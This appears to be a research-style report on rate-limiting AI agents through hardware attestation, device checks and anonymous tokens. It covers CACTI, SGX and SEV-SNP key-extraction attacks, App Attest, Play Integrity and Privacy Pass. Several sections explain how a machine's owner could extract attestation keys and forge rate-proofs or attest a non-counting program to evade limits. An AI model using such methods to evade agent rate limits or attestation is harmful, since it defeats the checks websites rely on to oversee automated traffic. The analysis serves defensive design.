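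Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect copies of itself without a counter. Each copy repeatedly fills the same part of the processor's cache and measures whether something else has displaced its data. In their tests it reached an F1 score of up to 0.99, where 1 means no missed copies and no false alarms. They designed it for cloud servers, where they say SGX has no hardware counters. CloneBuster wouldn't replace the counter in CACTI, because an owner can restore an old file while running only one copy.

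## What broken hardware and leaked keys have shown

Even a well-built counter protects CACTI only as long as the TEE's keys stay secret. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from Intel's SGX since 2018, and in 2025 they did so on current servers with about $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD generally patch flaws that an attacker can exploit through software, but they mostly decline to fix those that require opening the machine, because they expect the machine to be in a guarded data centre. A site can't assume that when it sets a rate limit, because the person it wants to limit may own the machine.

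### What one stolen key is worth

A CACTI device depends on two secret keys. It signs rate-proofs with an anonymous key from the provisioning authority and enrols with an attestation key that the manufacturer vouches for.

An owner who extracts the anonymous key can sign proofs without the enclave. In the CACTI tests, the enclave took about 0.16 seconds per proof. At that speed, one processor core could sign 22,500 proofs an hour. The ticket site allows each device five searches an hour, so 22,500 proofs would equal the allowance of 4,500 uncompromised devices.

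The attestation key is even more useful to a cheat. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues point out in *SoK* that its holder can run any code outside SGX and still produce valid reports that the code is inside an enclave. The holder could enrol a program that never counts actions, and the authority would issue it a real signing key.

The researchers did much the same with PowerDVD, a program that uses SGX to hide Blu-ray decryption keys. They extracted the attestation key from an unpatched Intel Core i7 and ran PowerDVD's enclaves outside SGX. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the team's SGX.Fail website, the service that issues the disc keys couldn't distinguish this version from a real one and sent it the keys.

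Scrappy's limit survives a leaked key, but systems that attest a whole agent, such as Omega, are as exposed as CACTI.

### The main public cases

The table covers attacks on SGX and on the two main kinds of confidential virtual machine, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

| Case | Target | What researchers obtained | Access and equipment | Vendor response |
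|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, August 2018 | SGX | Enclave memory, attestation keys | Software on the machine | Intel patched it |
| ÆPIC Leak, August 2022 | SGX on newer chips | Parts of enclave memory, attestation keys | Software on the machine | Intel patched it, but went on trusting unpatched machines for months |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Enclave data, a genuine attestation for an altered virtual machine | Physical access, under $50 | Intel called it out of scope |
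| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | A key for forging attestations | Physical access, about $1,000 | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | A key for forging Intel attestations, secrets from AMD virtual machines | Physical access, about $1,000 | Intel called it out of scope; AMD planned no fix |
| BadFuse, 2026 | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | The root secret behind a chip's attestation keys | Software, with full control of the server | AMD saw no need to act |

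### Extracting keys through software

The Foreshadow attack let software on a machine read whatever an enclave kept in memory. Intel issued an update to its microcode, which controls how a processor carries out instructions, and later chips didn't have the flaw. But researchers found other leaks in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023.

ÆPIC Leak is the best-documented example of what happens between the discovery of a hardware flaw and its repair. Its discoverers told Intel in December 2021 and published in August 2022. Van Schaik's team then bought an affected server and joined it to Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. They extracted the master key to the network's transactions and the server's anonymous EPID attestation key. Intel's attestation service still rated the machine as trusted.

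Intel had planned to stop trusting unpatched machines in March 2023. After the team reported its results, Intel moved the date to November 29, 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. So for at least 16 weeks after publication, a valid attestation was no evidence that a machine's keys were safe.

SGX.Fail reports that inexpensive PCs with the flaw were widely available. The attack was "software-only", but it still required control of the whole machine, which the machine's owner has by default. A customer renting a cloud machine couldn't have carried it out, though an administrator at the cloud company plausibly could have.

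Patches also reached owners slowly. SGX machines that used EPID needed a new BIOS, the software that starts a computer, before Intel would trust them again. Van Schaik and colleagues examined updates from six manufacturers for six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to release updates for half its affected products. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. Owners then had to install the updates, which many probably never did. Intel has since let operating systems deliver such updates on machines that use its newer attestation.

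A provisioning authority would have to decide whether to accept unpatched machines in the meantime. Rejecting them shuts out honest people whose manufacturer is late with a patch, while accepting them enrols devices whose keys their owners can extract using published methods. PowerDVD accepted unpatched machines, which let the researchers break in.

AMD has had similar flaws, including CVE-2024-56161, which let someone with administrator rights load malicious microcode. AMD disclosed and patched it, and a verifier can check in the attestation report whether a machine has the patch.

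A more recent attack undermines that kind of check. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key, derived from a root secret in the chip, so that a key stolen from old firmware can't sign for new firmware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge attestations for any firmware version, including fully patched ones, so requiring the latest firmware would not make a site safer.

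AMD replied in April 2026 that it didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one, MilanLaunchy. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked MilanLaunchy since 2021. This protects servers that stay on current firmware, but Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall old firmware, as SEV-SNP's threat model allows. Their assumption is the right one for a rate limit, because an agent platform that owns its servers can choose their firmware and needs to extract the secret only once.

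Some reported extractions do not yield a usable key. In August 2024, researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted both secret keys that Intel burns into an SGX chip. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* counters that the extracted keys were still encrypted and that the flaw affected only end-of-life processors.

Phones offer no obvious refuge, since van Schaik and colleagues also cite hardware attacks on TrustZone.

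### Reading the wires between processor and memory

The three attacks from 2025 use a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. SGX is supposed to withstand this by encrypting whatever leaves the chip. But on current servers, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker reading the memory traffic can learn which encrypted values stand for which data.

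Battering RAM is the cheapest of these attacks, with equipment costing under $50, against about $1,000 for WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). It can also redirect memory traffic, which lets it replay old encrypted data. The researchers used this to make an AMD server attest a tampered virtual machine as genuine (Keysight, 2025). An operator could use the same weakness to make a server report the measurement of the genuine counting program while running a version that doesn't count.

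The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks can recover the key that signs attestations on Intel servers just by observing traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. In one TEE.fail demonstration, the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

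TEE.fail can't copy AMD's attestation key from main memory, because AMD doesn't keep it there, but it can still recover secrets from inside an AMD virtual machine. Those secrets would include a CACTI-style signing key, and an attacker needs only that key to sign proofs without keeping a count.

Extracting a key could be a cheaper way to evade a limit than buying more processors. In 2020, the $1,000 that WireTap's equipment costs would have bought 14 low-end SGX processors, which would have allowed 70 searches an hour at the ticket site. An operator using WireTap would also need a suitable server, but one extracted key would then allow thousands of searches an hour, and the equipment could be reused on the next machine.

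Microcode can't fix this, because the encryption is built into the chip. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and is also out of scope, but AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

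### When the owner is the attacker

The original SGX was built for a more hostile setting. Jackson lists the machine's owner among the physical attackers its memory encryption was meant to resist. According to *TEE Anchor*, that encryption varied with every write, so the consumer version resisted the kind of attack used in 2025. But VoltPillager, a 2021 attack that was also outside the threat model, recovered encryption keys from SGX by disturbing the processor's voltage externally.

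Intel gave up the stronger encryption when it moved SGX to servers, partly because it slowed memory down. That choice is defensible in a cloud, where the customer wants to keep secrets from the cloud company's software and staff, and the company has good reason to keep out strangers who might tamper with the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that these are now all that protects the attestation keys.

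When a website uses attested counters to enforce a rate limit, it relies on the attestation, while whoever runs the agents would benefit from a lower count. That party may also control physical access to the hardware. If an agent platform owns its data centre, the guards there work for the platform, and a home user can open their own computer without anyone's permission.

The WireTap researchers recommend that networks restrict who can join as a trusted node. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, already did this with its BuilderNet system. In response to TEE.fail, it pointed out that BuilderNet's operators must use approved clouds, where they can't reach the hardware. A provisioning authority could adopt the same rule for agents. This would suit a platform that rents its servers from a separate cloud company with no interest in the agents' counts. It would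 exclude platforms that own their servers and all household devices, which CACTI set out to enrol.

The authority would also need evidence of where a machine is. According to the essay, Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a virtual machine runs on its premises, while Google's attestations for TDX and SEV-SNP lacked such a signature at the time of writing. The endorsements that *TEE Anchor* proposes wouldn't help against a dishonest platform that signs for its own servers, because the scheme assumes attackers can't physically reach the machines.

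### How anyone would notice a stolen key

EPID's signature-based revocation can expel a cheating CACTI device, but only after someone has identified one of its signatures as fraudulent. Suppose the ticket site normally receives 20,000 rate-proofs an hour and one day receives 42,500. The extra 22,500 might come from a stolen key or from a popular concert going on sale, and the proofs look the same either way. If the site guesses and reports an honest visitor's signature, the authority locks out that visitor's device.

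The TEE.fail researchers made their forgery public by running a bot that produced fake attestations on request, signed with a genuine key. This made Intel's job easier, because someone who used a stolen key secretly would give it no comparable evidence. That November, Intel updated its revocation lists so that the bot's attestations would fail, and invited anyone who suspected misuse of a key to report it. The update protects only verifiers that download the new list. A sample verification tool that came with the bot contained an older copy and kept accepting the forgeries.

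Unlike the old EPID attestations, today's attestations show which chip a key came from, even when they are forged, because Intel's and AMD's certificates tie each attestation key to an identifier for the chip. An authority could therefore notice the same chip enrolling too often, or refuse to enrol it twice. This limits how many signing keys a thief can obtain, although under CACTI a thief needs only one.

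Intel has proposed a scheme for recording who owns a machine, using an identifier that changes when the owner performs an SGX factory reset. Resetting helps an honest owner recover from a leak, because forgeries under the old identity stop matching the owner's current records. But an authority that recognised machines only by that identifier would mistake a reset machine for a new one and give it another allowance.

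The authority can renew the whole group's keys without identifying the thief. It only needs reason to believe that some key has leaked, such as a published attack on a processor model it accepts. Secret Network took a similar step in October 2022, when it stopped all new registrations three days after van Schaik's team confirmed the attack. It readmitted unaffected hardware in November and later replaced its master key, but the old key could still decrypt past transactions. New keys restore a rate limit more completely, because rate-proofs are useless once their time has passed.

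Deciding who may rejoin is difficult. After a software flaw, the authority can require the patch, but this excludes owners who are still waiting for it. No patch fixes a memory-bus attack, so an owner could enrol the same server again and extract its new key. To prevent that, the authority would have to turn away every affected model outside an approved data centre. Intel's list of affected servers runs from third-generation Xeon Scalable processors to Xeon 6. Since Intel has also withdrawn SGX from consumer chips, hardly any current Intel machine would qualify for use at home.

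Short-lived certificates, which expire unless the device renews them, limit the damage from a stolen signing key even if nobody notices the theft. At 22,500 proofs an hour, a thief could produce 3.8 million proofs before a one-week certificate expires, but only 540,000 before a one-day certificate does. However, shorter lifetimes mean that devices must contact the authority more often. If devices renew just before they visit a site, the authority and the site could compare times to work out who visited, a weakness that Akama and colleagues find in some other anonymous tokens.

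Certificate expiry works best against a thief who has copied a signing key from someone else's device and can't return to copy the next one. But an owner who has extracted the attestation key from their own machine can forge a new enrolment each time the certificate expires, until the manufacturer revokes that key.

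## What deployed device checks count and reveal

CACTI and Scrappy remain prototypes, but Apple and Google already offer device checks to developers, and several include a count. These counts work only inside apps. The checks available to websites show only that a device passed, not how often it has acted.

### A counter that restarts with the app

Apple's App Attest lets an app's developer confirm that requests come from an unmodified copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes the steps. The app creates a key on the device and sends the developer's server an attestation for it, which the server checks against Apple's certificates before storing the public key with the user's record. The app can then sign important requests with its key. Each signed request, which Apple calls an assertion, includes a counter of how many assertions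 the app has signed with that key.

The counter starts at 0, and the server should accept an assertion only if its counter is higher than the last one. This helps stop someone from recording a request and sending it again. It doesn't limit the rate of requests, because the counter has no time window or threshold.

A developer could use App Attest's counter to enforce a rate limit. If the ticket seller from the earlier examples had an app, its server could record a counter value of 40 at noon and refuse any assertion numbered above 45 until one o'clock. But the server could also count the requests itself, since it checks them all against the same stored key. The device's counter would add only a count of assertions that the app signed but never sent. The server also knows which user each key belongs to, so App Attest doesn't provide the anonymity that CACTI was designed for.

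Each new key's counter starts at 0. For privacy reasons, App Attest keys don't survive when a user reinstalls the app, restores the device from a backup or passes the device on to someone else. Apple therefore offers a second number, which its *Assessing fraud risk* calls a risk metric. It is the approximate number of keys that a device has attested for the app over the past 30 days. The developer's server requests it by sending Apple a receipt that came with the attestation. A high number may mean that one compromised device is signing requests for many altered copies of the app.

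The metric counts keys, so a device that makes 5,000 searches an hour with a single key still scores 1. The number is also slow to change, because Apple will not update it before a date given in each receipt. In Apple's sample receipt, that date is a month after the receipt's creation.

Until recently, App Attest mattered little for agents that work on a desktop computer, but Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes its extension to macOS 27. On a Mac, the developer's server must also check that the key's access policy corresponds to the computer's full security mode. Apple tells developers that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, and that they should treat the result as one part of a risk assessment.

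### A few bits on the manufacturer's server

Apple's older DeviceCheck service stores two bits for each device. According to Apple's *Accessing and modifying per-device data*, the developer's server can read and change them, and Apple also reports the month of the last change. Apple's *DCDevice* says the developer decides what the bits mean and when to reset them, for example after a user sells the device.

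Two bits are enough to count from 0 to 3. A ticket app could use them to count each device's purchases and reset the count when the month changes, which would limit each device to three purchases a month. The owner couldn't roll back the count by restoring an old file, because the count is stored on Apple's server. CACTI needs a monotonic counter in the device to get the same protection. But Apple takes part in every check and can see which developer is asking about which device.

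Google is testing a similar feature called device recall, which stores three bits per device, enough to count to seven. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* says the feature can recognise a device the developer has flagged even after the owner resets it.

### Google's hourly count

Device recall is part of Play Integrity, Google's service for checking Android devices and apps. An app requests an integrity token, and the developer's server receives a verdict on the device and the app. On Android 13 and later, the usual verdict for a genuine device includes hardware-backed proof that it booted a certified version of Android.

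An optional part of the verdict comes closer to a rate limit than anything Apple offers. It shows how often the app has requested a token on that device in the past hour. Google's *Integrity verdicts* divides the count into four levels, with different thresholds for the two kinds of request that an app can make:

| Level | Standard requests in the last hour | Classic requests in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
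| 1 | 10 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
| 2 | 11 to 25 | 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 26 to 50 | 11 to 15 |
| 4 | More than 50 | More than 15 |

If the ticket app made one classic request per search, a device would reach level 2 on its sixth search in an hour, which happens to match the seller's limit of five. No level would match a limit of three searches, or of a hundred. An agent that makes 51 standard requests gets the same level as one that makes 5,000. The count covers token requests, so it equals the number of searches only if the app requests a token for every search.

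Google intends the signal as a warning, not a limit. It suggests that developers compare the level with what they expect from a typical device, and says that an unusually high volume may indicate automated traffic. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, Google generates the default verdict on its own servers, and presumably keeps the hourly count there too. If so, the phone's owner has no local record to tamper with, but Google can see how often each app checks each device.

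| Check | What it counts | Who keeps the count | Who sees it | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Attest counter | Assertions signed with one key | The device reports it, and the developer stores the last value | The developer | Apps |
| App Attest risk metric | Keys attested on a device in about 30 days | Apple | Apple and the developer | Apps |
| DeviceCheck | Whatever the developer stores in two bits | Apple | Apple and the developer | Apps |
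| Play Integrity activity level | One app's token requests on a device in the last hour | Apparently Google | Google, and the developer as a level | Android apps |
| Play Integrity device recall | Whatever the developer stores in three bits | Google | Google and the developer | Android apps |

A company that also sells tickets through a website needs a separate limit there. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its allowance in the app can continue in a browser.

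### A token from the device's maker

Apple and Cloudflare brought device checks to the web in 2022 with Private Access Tokens. In *Private Access Tokens*, Tatoris and Guerreiro describe what happens when someone with an iPhone visits a website that uses Cloudflare. Cloudflare asks the browser for a token, and the browser asks Apple to check the device. If the device passes, Apple asks an issuer that the website trusts to produce a token. The issuer sends it to the browser, which passes it to the website. The visitor doesn't see a CAPTCHA or any of these steps.

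The tokens use a protocol called Privacy Pass, and the design limits what each party knows. Apple, the attester, knows the device but not which website the person is visiting, while the issuer knows the website but nothing about the device. The website learns that some device passed the check, and it also sees the requested page and the network address, which it needs in order to respond.

Tatoris and Guerreiro describe no rate limit, but this division determines where one could go:

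- **The attester** could limit how many tokens each device gets. Since it doesn't know the website, the limit would cover all websites together, with the same drawbacks as CACTI's global list.
- **The issuer** could limit how many tokens it produces for a website. Since it doesn't know the device, one busy agent could use up the tokens meant for everyone else.
- **The website** could count the tokens it receives, but not how many came from the same device.

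To limit each device to five searches an hour on one website, someone has to keep a separate count for each pair of device and website. The issuer could help the attester do this by giving it a scrambled label for each website that the attester can't decode. The attester would then know how many websites a device visits and how often, but not which ones.

With or without a limit, the visitor has to trust the attester and the issuer not to combine their records. The two could work out which device visited which website by comparing the times of their requests. In the example, Cloudflare is the issuer and also handles the website's traffic, so the visitor's privacy depends on Apple and Cloudflare keeping their data apart. Tatoris and Guerreiro state that the two companies don't exchange device data. They also state that Apple doesn't learn the visitor's network address, but they describe the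 browser contacting Apple and don't explain what hides the address.

They expected the tokens to remove nearly all CAPTCHAs for people with supported Apple devices, and more than 65% of Cloudflare's customers already used the setting that requests them. The steps they describe don't support their claim that visitors can use the tokens to "prove they're human", because nobody has to touch the device. An agent controlling Safari on a Mac should receive tokens just as the Mac's owner would.

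### What a touch proves

Cloudflare had also tried a check that requires the visitor to act, the Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood, in which they touch a security key or use a fingerprint or face sensor. Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022), in *Let The Right One In*, explain that it uses WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with such devices, but without an account. The website sends a fresh challenge, the visitor touches the key, and the key signs a statement that the website can trace to the manufacturer. The website then discards the key's details.

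The researchers first tested the security key check on 17 Cloudflare employees, who each used a key and solved an hCaptcha picture puzzle. Everyone completed both tasks. The key took 13.5 seconds on average and the puzzle took 25, and 15 of the 17 preferred the key. On a standard usability questionnaire, the key scored 77.1 and the puzzle scored 65.3.

A public demonstration then recorded 1,896 sessions over eight days, and visitors passed the check in 919 (48.5%). Successful attempts took 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 24.5 seconds for a sample of 8,262 real hCaptcha puzzles, some of which bots may have solved. Of the 93 people who answered a survey, 75% said they were likely to use the new check when they could, and 60% felt confident that it preserved their privacy.

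These results probably overstate how well the system works, because many of the visitors came from Cloudflare's blog and chose to try it. Even so, about half the sessions failed, mostly because the visitor's combination of device, operating system and browser didn't work. The fingerprint sensor on a MacBook worked in Safari, for example, but not in Chrome. Whalen and colleagues conclude that websites should offer the check as an alternative, not as the only option.

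Neither test measured how well the check keeps programs out. The researchers acknowledge that a mechanical device can press a touch-sensitive key, and they consider fingerprint and face sensors resistant to this. But a fingerprint shows only that a person was there at that moment. The person may touch the sensor and then let an agent take over the browser, or may be paid to approve challenges for agents all day. At 10.6 seconds per check, one worker could pass about 340 an hour, compared with about 147 picture puzzles, so anyone paying by the hour would spend less than half as much per check as per puzzle.

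Cloudflare limits some of this by including the visitor's network address and browser details in the challenge, so a program elsewhere can't reuse the answer. It also lets the visitor in only if the rest of the request looks human. But an agent working in the same browser has the same address and browser details, so Cloudflare has to recognise it by its behaviour.

The check can't limit how often an agent acts either. To protect privacy, the FIDO Alliance requires at least 100,000 devices to share each attestation key, so a website can't recognise repeated touches of the same security key.

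### Hiding who made the key

A website using this check still learns the make and model of the visitor's key. Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) points out that this can help identify someone when combined with details such as language and browser. Some manufacturers also sell too few keys to fill a batch of 100,000.

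Cloudflare therefore developed a version based on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website supplies a list of attestation keys it accepts. The visitor's browser puts the relevant key into a commitment, which fixes the key's value while keeping it secret. The browser then proves that this key signed the website's challenge and is on the list, without revealing which key it is.

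The first proof takes most of the work. Security keys sign using an elliptic curve called P-256. Proving facts about those signatures is easiest on a second curve whose number of points equals the size of the number system behind P-256, and Cloudflare had to construct such a curve. The second proof takes little computation even for long lists, since each extra entry adds one multiplication.

The browser takes a few seconds to generate the full proof, and the website takes a few hundred milliseconds to verify it, much longer than for a CACTI rate-proof. The zero-knowledge version works with security keys that people already own, but Cloudflare hadn't put it into production when it published the design. It reveals less than the original and also provides no count.

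### The dispute over Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would give websites in general something similar to Play Integrity. A web page could request a signed verdict from the browser on the device and software it was running on. An attester, such as the operating system's maker, would issue the verdict. The proposal was meant to help websites detect bots, fake ad views and cheating in games.

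Its supporters also argued that it could improve privacy. A website that can't verify a device often collects details about it instead. Tatoris and Guerreiro give screen sizes, fonts and touch events as examples, and describe this collection as expensive and disrespectful to users. A signed verdict could replace some of that data. Google reports that requiring hardware-backed checks on Android 13 and later cut the device signals it needs for a default verdict by about 90%.

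Critics objected that websites would start to refuse anyone whose browser, operating system or device the attester hadn't approved. To prevent this, the engineers had considered having browsers withhold the verdict on a small share of visits, so that websites couldn't require one. A rate limit would then have had the same gap as CACTI's fallback, because websites would have had to let in some clients without proof. According to Hashim (2026), in *Google’s New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users*, Google abandoned the proposal after a backlash.

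The dispute returned after Google announced Cloud Fraud Defense on April 23 (PiunikaWeb, 2026). This successor to reCAPTCHA can show a suspicious visitor a QR code to scan with a phone. Google says the scan proves a human is present and stops AI agents from taking over accounts. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services to complete the scan, and some independent versions of Android don't include Play Services. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that companies will be able to block people who chose those versions to avoid tracking and ads.

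Doctorow's objection does not fully apply yet. Google labels the QR check an experimental preview and offers visual and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. The puzzles keep people with unapproved phones from being shut out, but they also let an agent avoid the phone check. Google could close that gap by removing the puzzles, but the objection would then apply in full.

The makers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, object to app checks for the same reason. In a statement quoted in *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026), they argue that Play Integrity and App Attest will "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition" as more services adopt them. Tsai also quotes a report that the European Union's age-verification project now requires hardware attestation to prevent people from copying credentials. The GrapheneOS objection also applies to a website that requires rate-proofs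 from every client.

### What became of the hardware CACTI assumed

CACTI's designers expected to find SGX in ordinary PCs, but Intel dropped it from its consumer line with the 11th generation of Core processors. In a support article last reviewed in April 2022, Intel told owners of these and newer chips that they couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, because the discs' copy protection relied on SGX. Intel's (2025) datasheet for the 12th generation lists SGX among the technologies the processors no longer support.

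Intel vice president Rao gives the company's reasons in *Rising to the Challenge*, writing that it moved consumer PCs to security technologies designed for particular uses while continuing with SGX on its Xeon server processors. Intel was referring customers to this post by January 2022, less than two years after the CACTI paper.

Intel stated in October 2022 that every consumer processor with SGX supported EPID, its anonymous attestation scheme. It said newer Xeon Scalable chips lacked EPID mainly because data-centre customers wanted to rely less on Intel. So the chips that could attest anonymously were mostly older consumer models.

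Intel restricted the developer version of its EPID service from September 29, 2024, and shut down the whole service the following April, according to its *End of Life Announcement*. One reason Intel gives is that many of the products that used the service were no longer supported. An old laptop that can attest only through EPID can therefore no longer attest to a CACTI provisioning authority through Intel.

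### Where an agent would show up

Of these checks, the optional app access risk signal in Google's Play Integrity comes closest to detecting an agent. It shows whether other apps running on the phone have permission to view the screen or control the device. An agent that operates a ticket app by reading the screen and tapping buttons may need both permissions.

The signal doesn't show that the other app is using its permissions, or that it contains an AI model. A remote support program could produce the same result. Google also excludes accessibility services that have passed its review, so that people who depend on them aren't flagged. It evaluates the signal only on phones, tablets and foldable devices. An agent that controls the phone from outside, without an app on it, might not be detected.

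None of the App Attest checks described here distinguishes an agent's click from a user's. If an agent on a Mac clicks the search button in a genuine ticket app, the app signs a valid assertion and its counter goes up by one, just as it would for a user. The developer can tell that the app is unmodified and how many requests it has signed. An operator with 200 Macs would have 200 keys, each with a modest count and a risk metric of 1.

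An agent on an ordinary cloud server can't get a Private Access Token or pass Play Integrity, however slowly it works, because it isn't running through an Apple device or a certified Android device. A website that relied on these checks would hinder an agent making two searches an hour from a data centre more than one making hundreds through somebody's Mac.

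## Drafts that count agent requests without special hardware

An agent in a data centre can't pass Apple's or Google's device checks, but its user normally has an account with the platform that runs it. Several draft standards use such accounts to limit request rates without requiring a protected chip. A company vouches for a user it knows, and the agent then carries a cryptographic credential valid for a limited number of requests.

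### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Most published figures cover all automated traffic, including search engの crawlers and programs that collect text to train AI models. Rescorla and Barnes cite automated shares of about 35% for Wikimedia and more than 50% for Cloudflare. Gadget Review's *Cloudflare, Chrome, Edge, and Firefox Are Building a Way to Kill CAPTCHAs* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, put the share at roughly 57%, with a peak of 62% in one week.

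These numbers depend on what one counts. Bob Rudis, who has worked on internet-wide measurement, described the dispute on ai.rud.is in June 2026. Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of Cloudflare, argues that Prince quoted the share for HTML pages only. Cloudflare's dashboard also shows about two-thirds of all traffic coming from people. Both figures can be correct, since a person's browser also loads images and scripts, which many bots skip. In the same data, search crawlers were the largest group of bots, and agents acting for users were the smallest.

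Agents are growing fastest, however. In Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 5, 2026), Bryan Becker expects that they may soon overtake human browsing. But Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, points out that Becker gives no current figure for agents and doesn't say when they would overtake humans.

How this traffic arrives is better documented than its volume. Becker focuses mainly on personal agents that run in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Their users share the platform's network addresses, so an address identifies the platform and not the person. Websites could once block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off, but Becker argues that this stops working when most traffic comes through agents.

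Websites can at least check which platform sent a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, formed a working group for this in October 2025, according to the IETF's *WG Action* (2025). Under its approach, called Web Bot Auth, platforms sign their requests, as OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division already do. Cloudflare does not want to extend this to individual users, because signatures tied to individuals would let websites track them.

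### An identifier for each account

A website whose visitors log in can already use Cloudflare's Hashed User ID to block one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the same agent. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* explains that the company converts each user's login credentials into an opaque identifier unique to that website.

The identifier conceals the username from staff who read the traffic data, but the website can still see which users are most active, along with those users' network addresses, locations, devices, browsers and recent logins. CACTI and Scrappy aim to avoid a lasting identifier like this. Another website gets a different identifier for the same person, so the two sites can't match their visitors by comparing identifiers, but Cloudflare creates both. Cloudflare says in its documentation that it encrypts the login credentials, but in its announcement it says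 that it hashes usernames. The difference matters because whoever holds the key can reverse encryption.

A website could limit the rate of requests per identifier, but a ticket search that needs no login produces no identifier, and a person with ten accounts has ten identifiers. Cloudflare's feature is in early access for large customers who opt in. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) notes that Cloudflare still treats passing a user's context through an agent as a future goal.

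### A hundred tokens an hour

Privacy Pass, the protocol behind Apple's Private Access Tokens, works without a device check if someone else vouches for the client. In *Anonymous credentials*, Cloudflare suggests that the agent platform act as the attester, as Apple does for iPhones, and gives the example of a limit of 100 tokens per user per hour.

The user logs in to the platform, which confirms that the user has tokens left to draw. For each token, the user's software picks a random 32-byte number *k*, called a nullifier, and disguises it before sending it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature σ on *k*. The pair (*k*, σ) is the token. When the agent requests a page, it sends the token, and the website checks that the signature is valid and that *k* has not been used before.

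With RSA signatures, the disguise is a multiplication. In simplified form, let *m* be a hash of *k*, *e* the issuer's public exponent, *d* its private exponent, and *r* a random number that the software keeps secret. All the arithmetic is modulo the issuer's public modulus. The software sends *m* · *r*^*e*, and the issuer returns

(*m* · *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* · *r*.

Dividing by *r* leaves *m*^*d*, an ordinary signature on a number that the issuer has never seen. Even if the website later shows the token to the issuer, the issuer can't tell when or for whom it signed the token. If the platform runs the agent's browser, it can see the user's visits anyway, so the tokens protect the user only from the website and the issuer.

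If an agent draws 100 tokens at 10:00 and by 10:20 has spent 60 on a ticket site and 40 on a forum, it has to wait until 11:00 to use either site again if both turn away requests without a token, because the allowance covers all websites together. The user can't safely spend one token at two sites, because the sites could compare *k* and link the visits, so this kind of token can't give each user 100 requests per site.

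An agent can also exceed the limit in short bursts by saving up tokens, which stay valid for as long as the issuer's public key does. If the issuer changes its key once a day, an idle agent could collect 2,400 tokens and use them all in a few minutes. Changing the key hourly would prevent this, but every website would have to fetch a new key each hour. Websites can't cancel tokens. If an agent misbehaves with its first token, the website can refuse that request but can't recognise the agent's other 99 tokens.

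Issuing each token requires about 0.5 kB of traffic, because the software sends 256 bytes and receives 256 back. A hundred tokens take about 50 kB, so a platform with 10,000 users who all draw their full allowance would exchange about 500 MB an hour with the issuer. Cloudflare calls this manageable but not ideal. Including the 288 bytes of the token itself, the total is about 0.8 kB per token, compared with 1.92 kB per check for CACTI. Cloudflare reports handling billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses.

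### One credential for many requests

Two newer schemes replace the stack of tokens with a single credential. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group has been discussing both.

With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the user contacts the issuer once and receives a credential with a limit of 100. The software can derive up to 100 single-use tokens from it for the ticket site and another 100 for the forum. Each token comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it belongs to a credential the issuer granted. Neither site can link the tokens to one another, and the agent can send several at once. ARC is similar to a scheme that Camenisch and colleagues published in 2006. Current security chips can't run that scheme, but this isn't a problem for ARC because it doesn't need a chip.

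An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) carries a balance. The simplest credential of this kind contains a nullifier and a counter. The website checks that the nullifier is new and the counter is above zero, then issues a replacement with a fresh nullifier and a counter one lower. If the website could read the counter, it might recognise a visitor who returns with exactly 63 requests left. With ACT, the agent therefore proves that enough of the balance remains, and the website reduces the balance without seeing it.

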